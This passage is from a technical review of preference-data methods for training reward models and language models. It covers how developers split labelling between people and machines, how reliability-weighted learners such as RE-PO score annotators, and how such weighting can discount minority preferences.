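Banerjee and colleagues also tried spending $13,000 on a mixture of the two kinds of data, and on average it did no better than the better of the two alone. They divided the budget by price, without choosing which comparisons most needed a person. A simple example shows why that choice matters. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs. A language model charges a cent per pair and is right on 95% of the 800 easy pairs and half of the 200 hard ones. An expert charges $10 and is right on 95% of the easy pairs and 90% of the hard ones:

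| Who labels the pairs | Cost | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Language model only | $10 | 86% |
| Expert labels 200 random pairs | $2,010 | 88% |
| Expert labels the 200 hard pairs | $2,010 | 94% |
| Expert only | $10,000 | 94% |

The developer gets the expert's accuracy for a fifth of the price, but only by knowing which pairs are hard.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, propose a way to find them. A language model first labels every pair, and the developer trains a reward model on these labels. The developer then sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label:

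- Where it strongly agrees, the developer keeps the label.
- Where it strongly disagrees, the developer reverses the label without asking anyone.
- Where it finds little reason to prefer either response, or disagrees only mildly, people label some of the pairs.

The developer trains a new reward model on the labels that now look trustworthy, repeating the human labels to give them more influence, and then sorts the pairs again. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

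Xu and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's dialogue data and OpenAI's summaries. With human labels for 6% of the dialogues, the reward model agreed with human preferences 89.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for the language model GPT-4o alone. With human labels for 7% of the summaries, agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. At $1.30 a label, labelling 6% of 100,000 pairs costs $7,800, compared with $130,000 for all of them.

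They then trained language models on the resulting labels. The table shows how often another language model preferred their responses to those of the model before this training:

| Labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with the same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeting the human labels clearly worked better than assigning them at random, especially on dialogue. Human labels were also essential. In a separate test on dialogue, accuracy stayed at about 75% without them, and it was just as low when people labelled pairs but the developer neither repeated their labels nor left out the doubtful machine labels.

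The accuracy figures may not hold for an ordinary crowd. In Bai and colleagues' project, which produced the dialogue data, crowdworkers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. If both made independent errors equally often, each was right about 76% of the time, and no reward model could match their labels much more often than that. A score of 90% suggests the human labels in this test were far more consistent.

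The method also relies on the language model's labels being roughly right. If the language model makes the same mistake on many similar pairs, the reward model learns the mistake and predicts the wrong labels with high confidence, so the developer keeps them. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of these trusted labels, but the sample covers less than 0.1% of the data. The method may also reverse a correct label that contradicts the general pattern, much as Dawid and Skene's method discounted Faye's correct answers about drug interactions.

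*Hybrid Preferences*, by Miranda and colleagues, trains a model to predict how good a reward model would be after training on a given mixture of human and machine labels, then picks the mixture with the best predicted result.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used people mainly to guide automatic selection. People fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, and the pipeline selected tens of millions more. In an earlier test, adding 12 million unselected pairs to the starting data brought almost no improvement. At the project's prices, checking 500,000 pairs would cost between $50,000 and $350,000.

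A developer can also choose which kind of answer to buy. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for dividing a fixed budget between correct labels and comparisons of machine-generated labels. The method chooses the split that gives the most precise final estimate of the quantity the developer wants to know.

The same idea works when both teachers are models. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* describes a system in which a fast reward model scores most responses during training and passes the uncertain cases to a slower, more expensive language model. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), built for an online retailer's rule-based labelling, adds people as a third option. It estimates whether a quick answer from a language model is enough, whether step-by-step reasoning would help, or whether a person should decide. It treats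 the human reviewer's answer as correct, although the paper acknowledges that reviewers can disagree, especially about subjective rules.

RLTHF and the router both treat people as a single teacher. They can identify a question that a machine will probably get wrong, but they can't determine whether it needs a $1.30 annotator or a specialist. To make that choice, the router would need a price and an accuracy for each kind of person on each kind of question. People's accuracy is hardest to measure on the hard questions, because a developer is least likely to have gold answers for them.

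## Reliability weights in training language models

After collecting comparisons, a developer can no longer choose the teachers but can still decide how much weight to give each answer. Several recent methods estimate these weights from the answers themselves and use them when training a language model. The models usually improve, but it is less clear that they improve because the more reliable teachers get more weight.

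Most of these methods build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the language model itself as the reward model instead of training a separate one. A response has a high implied reward if the model being trained makes it much more probable than the starting model did. Training widens the gap in implied reward between the chosen and rejected responses, using the same logistic penalty that trains an ordinary reward model. Plain DPO gives equal weight to every teacher's answer, as pooling does.

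### How a low reliability weakens an answer

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the Crowd-BT formula, but with the language model's implied rewards in place of a separate reward for each item. An annotator's η is again the probability that they report the correct answer instead of reversing it. Training repeats three steps:

1. The learner calculates its confidence, w, that each answer is correct. If the model currently gives the chosen response a probability p of being the better one, then w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).
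2. It adjusts the language model to reduce the penalty −w ln(p) − (1 − w) ln(1 − p), which is lowest when p equals w. With w fixed at 1, this is the ordinary DPO penalty.
3. It sets each annotator's η to the average confidence in their answers. In practice the learner works in small batches and moves η a tenth of the way towards the average for each batch.

In RE-PO, each answer pushes on the reward gap with strength w − p, compared with 1 − p in ordinary training. Suppose an annotator prefers draft A of a letter to draft B, and the model has no preference yet, so p is 0.5 and w equals η. Ordinary training pushes the model towards A with strength 0.5, while RE-PO does so with strength 0.4 if the annotator's η is 0.9 and only 0.1 if it is 0.6. If η is 0.5, the annotator is guessing and the answer has no effect. If η is 0.2, the answer pushes the model towards B.

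The pull also depends on what the model already believes:

| Reward of the chosen draft minus the other | Ordinary training | η = 0.9 | η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

In ordinary training, the answers to which the model assigns the lowest probability influence it most. RE-PO treats a very improbable answer as a likely mistake, so even a reliable annotator has little influence when the model strongly prefers the other draft. As with Deep Crowd-BT, an annotator with knowledge the model lacks therefore loses influence. Cao and colleagues report that annotators whose labels systematically conflict with the model's evolving preferences end up with low reliabilities. They also warn that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to trust the wrong labels.

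### What RE-PO gained

The researchers trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, in which another language model compares their responses with a set of reference responses. The table gives win rates after a correction for the judge's liking for long responses:

| Training data | Model | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback prompts | Mistral 7B | 28.5% | 35.5% |
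| UltraFeedback prompts | Llama 3 8B | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| MultiPref | Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiPref | Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |

The largest gain, seven points, came on UltraFeedback and did not depend on distinguishing between annotators. Automatic reward models labelled the responses, and the data carry no annotator identities, so all the labels were treated as the work of one annotator. With a single η, confidence varies only with the probability that the language model itself assigns to each label. This can still help identify doubtful labels. One prompt asked only for a number from 1 to 14 classifying a text about a film. The response labelled as better gave the right number but then invented and answered further questions, and RE-PO's confidence in that label was 0.037.

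MultiPref is a better test, because 227 identifiable people labelled it and their disagreements are real. RE-PO gained 3.0 and 4.4 points there, and the gains were similar in size with a second AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. But the comparison is with plain DPO, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from estimating each person's reliability and how much from trusting implausible labels less. Running RE-PO on MultiPref with a single η shared by all annotators would separate the two effects.

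The size of the gain also depends on the settings. Every annotator starts with the same η, which the researchers set to 0.9. With Mistral on the UltraFeedback data, starting values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave win rates of about 31%, above plain DPO's 28.5% but well below the 35.5% reached with 0.9. The researchers used the settings that did best in this test for their main results, so some of the seven-point gain over plain DPO may be luck.

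Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge on the true ones if the model's probabilities are already exactly right and are not all 50%. This condition assumes that most of the problem is already solved, because a model with the right probabilities can be used to score annotators, much as questions with known answers are. They tested whether the result holds approximately in practice by adding errors to copies of UltraFeedback and treating GPT-4o's labels as the truth. The estimates followed the true reliabilities closely. But the errors were synthetic, so the test shows little about mistakes that many people share.

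### Settling the labels before training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates annotators' reliability before training the language model, so the estimates don't depend on the model. It applies the full Dawid–Skene method to three possible labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. Each annotator gets a table of nine probabilities, one for each combination of true and reported label. The reliability score q is the average of the three probabilities that the reported label matches the true one, so someone who guesses gets about 0.33.

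The method then uses these estimates twice. First, it works out the most probable true label for each comparison and discards the comparison if that label is a tie. Second, it gives each remaining comparison a weight in the DPO penalty. To find the weight, the learner ignores annotators who reported a tie and adds up the q scores on each side. If a share P of the total favours A, the agreement is

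s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

and the weight is ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ is a constant. Suppose that λ is 1 and that three annotators pick A while a fourth picks B:

| q of the three who pick A | q of the one who picks B | Share for A | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 each | 0.6 | 75% | 0.59 |
| 0.8 each | 0.4 | 86% | 0.69 |
| 0.4 each | 0.8 | 60% | 0.51 |

A unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one gets 0.50, so the weights change little. Most of the effect comes from the choice of labels. With Llama 3 8B on MultiPref, plain DPO won 35.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons after the length correction, and the full method won 38.3%. Removing the weights lowered the full method's win rate to 37.5%, while removing the reliability estimates lowered it to 35.8%, hardly better than plain DPO.

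Huang and colleagues tested their method with two models, two datasets and three training algorithms, and used an AI judge to score each combination in three ways. The method scored higher in 32 of the 36 comparisons, and they mark 15 of these gains as statistically significant. The largest gains came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that was unstable on one of the datasets. Training Llama with SimPO on HelpSteer2 lowered its uncorrected win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. With the new method, the win rate after training was 25.6%, still lower than before training.

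The disagreements in both datasets come from real people, but only MultiPref identifies the annotators. For HelpSteer2, the researchers treated each position in the list of judgements as if it were a person. They found consistent differences between the six positions, with reliabilities from 0.48 to 0.70, and took these as a sign that the positions carry useful information. But the number of judgements varies and the later positions are filled only for some pairs, so a low reliability there may reflect harder pairs instead of worse annotators. The researchers claim that the scores allow for the difficulty of the comparisons, but Dawid and Skene's model has no term for difficulty.

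Part of the gain may come from dropping disputed comparisons. On MultiPref, the method classed 29% of comparisons as ties, leaving about 7,400 for training, while an unweighted vote classed 12% as ties, leaving about 9,200. To test this explanation, Huang and colleagues removed the comparisons about which annotators had felt least confident, which helped less than their method did. A closer check would remove as many comparisons as the method does, choosing those with the narrowest votes.

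Another difficulty is that some annotators gave few answers. Huang and colleagues traced most reliabilities below 0.4 on MultiPref to people who had labelled very little. The average MultiPref annotator supplied about 184 labels, but the work was unevenly divided. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) split the dataset by date, and only 80 annotators had at least 50 usable labels in the earlier part and ten in the later part. Even 50 labels give only rough estimates of the six free numbers in an annotator's table.

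### Reliability of a single judgement

The methods above give each person one reliability for all questions. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, proposes reliability-aware preference learning, which gives each judgement its own reliability score. The method adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula according to how well an annotator's answer is expected to match their true preferences, given their knowledge and ability to judge the responses.

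We can think of the adjustment as giving each judgement its own β. Suppose annotators want accurate answers but have no time to check facts, so they pick the accurate response only 55% of the time. A learner that assumes a β of 1 will infer that people barely care about accuracy. One that uses the correct β of 0.2 for these judgements will infer a reward gap five times as large. When the learner still rates both responses equally, a single answer with a β of 0.2 shifts its estimate a fifth as much as one with a β of 1, but a consistent lean across many such answers implies a larger reward gap than the same lean would at a β of 1.

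Singhal and colleagues report a result in this direction. They tested the approach in a setting where annotators were likely to give unreliable feedback, and measured what the trained preference models valued. Their models valued factuality and other important features more than models trained with existing methods did. A score of this kind also doesn't need annotator identities if it depends only on the question. But it can create a preference that nobody has. If annotators could check the facts perfectly well but barely cared about them, a β of 0.2 would make accuracy look five times as important to them as it was.

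### Rating scales and answer keys

Some differences between people have nothing to do with who judges better. One person gives most responses 80 out of 100, while another gives equally good ones 50. Raj's PEBS, which corrects for such habits, models a person's rating as

rating = slope × reward model's score + offset

The PRISM dataset contains ratings from real people and identifies each person. Raj measures success by the typical error in predicting a person's other ratings, which fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale.

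Most of this gain came from the offset, since correcting it alone cut the error by 7.5%, compared with 8.6% for both corrections. The offset mainly captures how generously or strictly someone rates, and correcting it helps even if the reward model's scores are shuffled at random. When one person rates two responses, their offset cancels out of the difference, and a positive slope never changes which response comes first. The corrected model therefore predicted which of two responses a person preferred exactly as often as before, 68.3% of the time.

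A correction for rating habits therefore can't replace a reliability estimate for comparisons. On MultiPref, whose labels are preferences on a short scale, PEBS reduced the error by only 0.5%. On PRISM, it made predictions worse for 28% of the people. Raj recommends using the population's slope and offset until a person has given at least five ratings.

*REALM* (2026) estimates expertise from supervised labels, in which an annotator supplies the answer to a question instead of comparing two responses. It assumes that an annotator with expertise e gives a label with probability

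e × the model's probability for that label + (1 − e) / number of options

With two options, this formula is Crowd-BT with η = (1 + e)/2. Because e can't be negative, it describes careless annotators but not ones who reverse their labels. The researchers added simulated errors to five sets of questions with known answers and told the learner which annotator had given each label. REALM did better than ordinary training on the noisy labels in 152 of 162 configurations, and larger models gained more.

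Of the tests of these methods, this one measures success most clearly because it has an answer key, but it is also the furthest from human preferences. The simulated annotators made the kind of error that the method assumes, and each had the same expertise on every question. Even so, on one of the five sets, the learner had to adjust faster before it could tell good annotators from bad ones. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it doesn't apply to open-ended writing.

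### Experts and crowd workers on the same comparisons

Preference data don't come with known correct answers, so a developer might use experts' labels as a standard. The MultiPref dataset can be used to see how much difference this would make, because two crowd workers and two experts labelled each of its 10,461 comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

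*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other, as did the two crowd workers. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these, counting ties, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha calls 9.2% a floor, arguing that these comparisons are easier than the rest. However, these roughly 265 reversals are only 2.5% of the whole dataset. For the other comparisons, the figure depends on the rule for breaking ties within a group, and under one rule it reaches 29.8% of the dataset.

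The experts also disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all comparisons. MultiPref assumed that annotators within a group don't vary, and Jha takes this figure as proof that they do. This disagreement also makes one expert's label a poor standard for judging other annotators.

A smaller dataset, MT-Bench, gives similar results. In 246 of its cases, the benchmark's authors agreed among themselves, as did a group of recruited experts. The two groups gave different labels in 30.5% of these cases and chose opposite winners in 8.5%. Few datasets allow this comparison. In PRISM each conversation has only one participant, and HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave which score.

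Most of the disagreement on MultiPref averages out. Jha ranked the six language models in the dataset by win rate, and the ranking was the same with either group's labels. Switching groups still changed individual win rates by up to 2.8 percentage points, as large as many of the gains that Cao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues report. Jha estimates that if ten models were spread over the same range, there would be an 86% chance that switching groups would change the ranking.

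### Testing whether the weights are right

Researchers often test a reward model by how well it agrees with the majority of annotators. *ResponseRank*, a paper on learning preference strength, does this on the MultiPref dataset. This test can't show that reliability weights are correct, because the weights usually come from agreement too. A learner that gives more weight to annotators who agree with the majority will agree with the majority more often, whether or not the majority is right.

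The drug-interaction example, with Faye and her four misinformed colleagues, shows how misleading this can be:

| What the learner does | Agreement with the majority | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the four | 100% | 60% |
| Follows Faye | 60% | 100% |

A developer who looks only at the first column will pick the worse learner. Testing on held-out questions doesn't prevent this if the same teachers label them.

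Cao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used an AI judge, which avoids this circularity because its verdicts don't come from the annotators. But the judge scores the finished model's responses, which can improve for reasons unrelated to how the learner weighted the annotators. RE-PO is especially hard to assess this way because it discounts human answers that a language model rates as implausible, and another language model then judges the result. If the two models share preferences that people don't, RE-PO can score well by discounting sound human judgements. A second judge protects against the quirks of the first, but not against preferences they share.

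AI judges may also favour the crowd's preferences over the experts'. Jha had three open-weight models judge a sample of MultiPref. They agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, on the comparisons where their verdict didn't depend on the order of the responses. On Jha's main measure, which uses all the sampled comparisons, the lean towards the crowd was 2.2 to 4.3 points, and the uncertainty range reached zero for two of the three judges. Different judges scored RE-PO and Huang and colleagues' method, but if they have a similar lean, they would tend to penalise a method for trusting experts.

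MultiPref would allow a more direct test. A developer could estimate reliabilities from the crowd workers' labels alone, train a reward model on the weighted labels, and check it against the experts' labels. Limiting that check to comparisons on which both experts agree would leave about 5,200. If weighting raised the model's agreement with the experts, that would be evidence that it had given more weight to crowd workers who judge as experts do. The developer would still have to decide whether experts are the right standard. Using them is easier to defend for a question about drug doses than for a choice between two poems.

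## How reliability weighting can discount a different preference

Two readers who choose different poems may both be judging well. A learner that estimates reliability from agreement can still treat one of them as careless. The argument that reliability weights discount people who want something different has four premises:

1. Without gold questions, the learner scores teachers by how well their answers agree with the reward it has fitted to everyone's answers.
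2. When two groups want opposite things, the fitted reward follows the larger group.
3. People with a divergent preference disagree with that reward consistently, whenever the subject comes up.
4. The model has only one reward, so it can't represent what the smaller group wants.

If all four are true, the learner records the smaller group's preference as error and gives its members less weight.

### A minority of 30%

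Suppose 70% of the people who teach a writing assistant want blunt feedback on their drafts and 30% want gentle feedback. The two groups prefer different responses on 30% of the questions and the same response on the rest, such as which of two sentences is clearer. Everyone is equally careful and picks the response they prefer 90% of the time.

The fitted reward favours blunt feedback, so the learner counts an honest preference for gentle feedback as a mistake:

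| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reward on shared questions | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement with the reward on disputed questions | 90% | 10% |
| Agreement overall | 90% | 66% |
| Log-odds weight per person | 2.20 | 0.66 |
| Share of teachers | 70% | 30% |
| Share of total weight | 89% | 11% |

The minority's 66% is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10%. With that figure, each minority member gets less than a third of a majority member's weight, so the minority's share of the weight on disputed questions falls from 30% to about 11%.

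Blunt feedback wins with either set of weights, so the choice of weights doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to know which side is larger. Gentle feedback gets 34% of the votes with equal weights, including some mistaken votes from the majority, and 19% with reliability weights. But a learner that converts these shares into rewards infers a gap of 0.66 with equal weights and 1.44 with reliability weights. Suppose a gentle reply is also more accurate, and the extra accuracy is worth 1 unit of reward. The assistant then gives the gentle reply with equal weights and the blunt one with reliability weights.

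The majority also won't agree on everything. Suppose that on another question, 60% of the majority group prefers A, while the other 40% and the whole minority prefer B. Then 58% of all teachers prefer B. But with the weights learned from the other questions, B's supporters have only 47% of the total weight, so A wins.

The difference is more pronounced in small panels. If three members of the minority judge a pair one way and one member of the majority judges it the other way, the majority member outvotes them, with a weight of 2.20 against their combined 1.99.

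### Scoring people by agreement

Hosseini and colleagues state that their method, TriTrust-PBRL, measures a teacher's quality relative to whatever ranking the learned reward currently encodes. The methods for training language models in the previous section also rely on agreement, either with the model or with other annotators.

Developers can object that they have better ways to check quality. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces a preference dataset called Community Alignment, describes tests in which only one response is relevant to the request. A prompt might ask for an essay for a school science project, with the other responses being a recipe, a joke and a text about a Mediterranean cruise. Someone who likes gentle feedback can pass a test like this as easily as anyone else. These tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase, and the dataset's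 developers removed anyone who failed two or more. Across the whole project, they removed more than 350 people for failing several checks.

*PhyGround* (2026), a benchmark for physical reasoning in AI-generated video, takes a similar precaution. Its quality control removed 107 of 459 annotators. Because honest annotators sometimes disagree, it removed no one for disagreeing with their peers unless there was also a sign of careless work, such as giving a video the same score on every dimension.

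These checks weaken the argument where developers use them and then weight the remaining people equally. They don't help a developer who wants to weight the remaining people by reliability, since nearly all of them will have passed the checks. That developer needs either harder gold questions or a measure of how often people agree with each other. Harder gold questions can bring the problem back, because someone has to decide the right answers. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a survey of data annotation, notes that experts often overestimate how well people with intellectual disabilities understand simplified texts. A reader with an intellectual disability who correctly reports that a text is hard would fail a gold question written by an expert who thought it was easy.

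Some projects still exclude people for disagreeing. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of German TikTok comments about immigrants, dropped an annotator who had passed the attention checks. This person's average agreement with the others on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively was only 0.13, where 0 is chance. That could reflect confusion or a different view of what counts as negative, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found three datasets whose creators had excluded annotators for being inconsistent with the others.

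*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) describes CrowdTruth, a method meant to identify people who constantly disagree, without penalising disagreement with the majority. Its main rule marks workers as spammers if their agreement scores fall outside the standard deviation for the task. In the feedback example, the average agreement is 82.8% and the standard deviation is 11 points. The minority's agreement is 16.8 points below the average, so a rule like this would remove the whole minority. If two groups differ in agreement and nothing else varies, the smaller group always falls outside one standard deviation, however small the difference.

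### When the larger group decides

If two equally careful groups prefer opposite options in a pair, the larger group gives more of the answers, so the fitted reward is higher for the option that group prefers. The larger group also sets the direction of the reward in Hosseini and colleagues' method.

With three or more options, however, the largest group's favourite doesn't always rank first. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove that, with plentiful data in which every pair is equally common, the pooled reward ranks options by Borda count, the share of comparisons each one wins.

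Suppose the assistant can also give balanced feedback. Of its teachers, 60% rank blunt first, balanced second and gentle third. The other 40% rank balanced first, gentle second and blunt third. If nobody makes mistakes, the comparisons come out as follows:

| Option | Against blunt | Against balanced | Against gentle | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Balanced | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
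| Gentle | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

Blunt feedback beats each alternative head to head, but the pooled reward ranks balanced feedback first, as the smaller group would like. Balanced feedback wins because everyone prefers it to gentle feedback. If nobody had compared anything with gentle feedback, blunt would have come first. The larger group could also put blunt first by falsely claiming to prefer gentle to balanced feedback. Balanced would then drop to 40% and gentle would rise to 50%, leaving blunt first with 60%.

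In this example each group agrees with the fitted order on two of the three pairs, so the groups would receive equal reliability weights. The argument about silencing a minority therefore applies mainly to disputes with two sides, not to every smaller group.

Borda count can also work against a minority with much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer not to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these high-income users are 80% of the total, and that including the information lowers each one's reward by 1 unit but raises each low-income student's by 20. Including it would then raise the average reward by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1, or 3.2 units. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

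Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people's preferences differ, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average reward from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving extra weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Reliability weights would move the result further from the average in this case, because they would treat a low-income student who keeps asking about grants as an unreliable judge of what users want.

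The learned reward could still preserve some trace of the dispute, such as a smaller gap between the two options. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models on HelpSteer2 and MultiPref and checking them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores, predicted an average difference of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better response, 1.34 when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie.

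The researchers also tried to identify the most disputed pairs by looking for small predicted gaps. With Bradley–Terry models, this did slightly worse than chance, scoring 0.44 to 0.49 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Training on every individual answer instead of the majority's choice didn't help.

AI judges were no better at detecting disagreement. On MultiPref, a language model picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs with diverging preferences and 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. An evaluation with such a judge would therefore probably not reveal that a training method had discounted a minority's preferences, and might even give the method a higher score for doing so.

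### Slips, tastes and consistent disagreement

The argument holds only if the same people disagree in the same way each time. If someone's disagreements were random, it would be right to give them a lower weight.

Zhang and colleagues' list of causes includes matters of taste other than length and format. They attributed 14% of the disputes in MultiPref and 22% of those in HelpSteer2 to taste in creative writing, and 10% in both to how technical a response should be. In 20% of the MultiPref disputes, both responses refused the request and people disagreed about the better way to refuse. These percentages describe pairs of responses, so they don't show whether someone who preferred the longer response once would do so again. Identifying the causes is also partly a matter of judgement. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 disputes from each dataset, they agreed moderately,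 with a kappa of just under 0.6.

Researchers have to follow individuals to see whether people differ consistently. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that an annotator's judgements of different items are often correlated, and that majority voting wrongly treats them as independent. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) tested whether information about a person helps to predict their ratings. In its dataset, five people rated the offensiveness of each text from 0 to 4, and each person rated about 20 texts. A model given only the text was off by 0.88 points on average. A model also given the person's demographic details and answers to a survey about online life was off by 0.69, and its error in predicting how much people's ratings varied was a third lower.

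The researchers were especially interested in people who belong to the group that a text targets. The error in predicting these people's average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59. The researchers argue that members of the targeted group are usually well placed to judge the harm because they bear it and know more about it. If they are right, some of the disagreement may come from the majority's lack of knowledge rather than a different preference, and a learner that discounts the minority loses its best-informed teachers.

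This is good evidence that some disagreement is systematic, since personal information wouldn't make random slips easier to predict. It is weaker evidence about how common the problem is, because the study doesn't report how often a targeted group and the majority disagreed, and most of the error remained after the model had all the personal information. No single characteristic helped much. The best one, whether the person considered toxic posts a problem, gave an error of 0.87, and several, including gender and political leaning, gave about 1.0, worse than the text alone. Race, opinion about toxic posts and social media use together reduced the error to 0.79, as much as all the demographic details did.

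Reliability weighting can still discount a different preference when demographics predict people's answers only weakly. The learner in the feedback example uses no information about who the teachers are. The problem arises as long as each person's answers to the same kind of question tend in the same direction.

### One reward and one number for each person

All teachers share the same R in the Boltzmann formula, so it can explain a teacher's disagreement only through β. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and leave the problem of combining different values to social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions.

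We could defend the low weight. A developer who wants to know what most users want has good reason to discount people who want something else, because their preferences are poor evidence of the majority's. On this view, 66% accurately measures how well the minority predicts the majority, though the only mistake is calling it reliability.

But the single number is wrong even for this purpose. On the 70% of questions where both groups want the same thing, the minority's answers are right 90% of the time, as often as everyone else's. Their weight on these questions should be 2.20, but the learner uses 0.66. It therefore discounts good evidence about which sentence is clearer because the groups disagree about tone.

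Estimating reliability separately for each subject fixes this by giving the minority its full weight on shared questions, but it makes the other problem worse. On questions about tone, the minority's agreement is 10%, which corresponds to a weight of −2.20. A learner with signed trust would then count each minority vote for gentle feedback as a vote for blunt feedback. Gentle feedback would end up with 10% support, exactly as if everyone wanted blunt feedback and sometimes made mistakes. A learner that doesn't allow negative weights would give the minority a weight of zero on these questions, with the same result.

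With one reliability per person, inversion requires a wider disagreement:

| Share of questions in dispute | Minority's measured agreement | Weight per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 34% | −0.66 |

In the last row, the minority is as careful as in the first, but the learner treats the minority's members as adversaries and inverts their answers. It does this even on the 30% of questions where everybody agrees, so their votes there count against what they and the majority both want.

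### Whom quality filters remove

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether common filters remove careless people or people who disagree. They needed datasets that still contained the answers of known spammers, and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable. One was DICES-350, an AI safety dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 items. Its creators had marked 19 of these raters as spammers. The other was a survey in which 207 crowdworkers answered 16 questions about their work, and 40 of the workers were marked as spammers.

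The researchers ranked the annotators with three methods: CrowdTruth, average agreement with the other annotators, and MACE, a model that estimates how often each person is spamming. They then removed the lowest-ranked people, a few at a time, and compared the results with the non-spammers' answers.

On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than calling everyone genuine, which is right 81% of the time. On DICES-350, MACE and average agreement beat this baseline only when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and they did best when they removed 2% to 4%. Once a filter had removed more than about 5%, the average answers moved away from those of the genuine annotators, and the variety of answers generally shrank, fastest with CrowdTruth.

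The filters failed partly because they are based on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most of the real spammers were hard to tell apart from genuine annotators, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always clicks the most common answer agrees with others quite often, possibly more often than a careful person with an unusual opinion. In simulations, all three methods worked well against random clickers, but CrowdTruth and average agreement did no better than removing nobody when spammers always gave the most common answer.

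This is the most direct evidence that agreement filters remove dissenters, but it covers only two datasets, the spam labels are other people's judgements, and the main results aren't broken down by demographic group. The filters also removed people entirely, whereas a reliability weight usually only reduces their influence.

Evidence about particular groups comes mostly from attention checks in surveys, which don't measure agreement at all:

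- *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* used two checks. Of the people who reached them, 4% failed the first and 24% the second. The checks removed more people who were younger, male or less educated, and respondents in Brazil, India and Türkiye failed more often than those in Romania, Uruguay and the United Kingdom.
- *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources* found no significant link between failing a check and gender, age or ethnicity among 407 students. Students who identified as Black were more likely to fail at least one.
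- *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* compared 33 people who failed its checks with 919 who met every criterion. They differed on eight of ten questionnaires, including those on anxiety, ADHD and self-control.

The last result is hard to interpret, because careless clicking also distorts questionnaire scores. An attention check can correctly identify inattentive people and still change whose views end up in the data. If young men fail twice as often as older women, removing everyone who fails leaves a sample with fewer young men, even though no one filtered by age or sex. None of these studies measured how a reward-learning method weights people from different groups, so the size of any such effect in reward learning is unknown.

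### What an audit of β would find

Freedman and colleagues warn about biased estimates of β, which could arise if β tracks a teacher's seniority, education or cultural background. Prices could add to the problem if expert teachers cost more because they belong to privileged groups. The researchers propose auditing these estimates for demographic bias and placing fairness constraints on how the learner distributes its questions.

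The experiments don't test this warning, but it is plausible. For instance, a developer that scores annotators by how often they agree with its own researchers will tend to give higher scores to people who share the researchers' background and taste.

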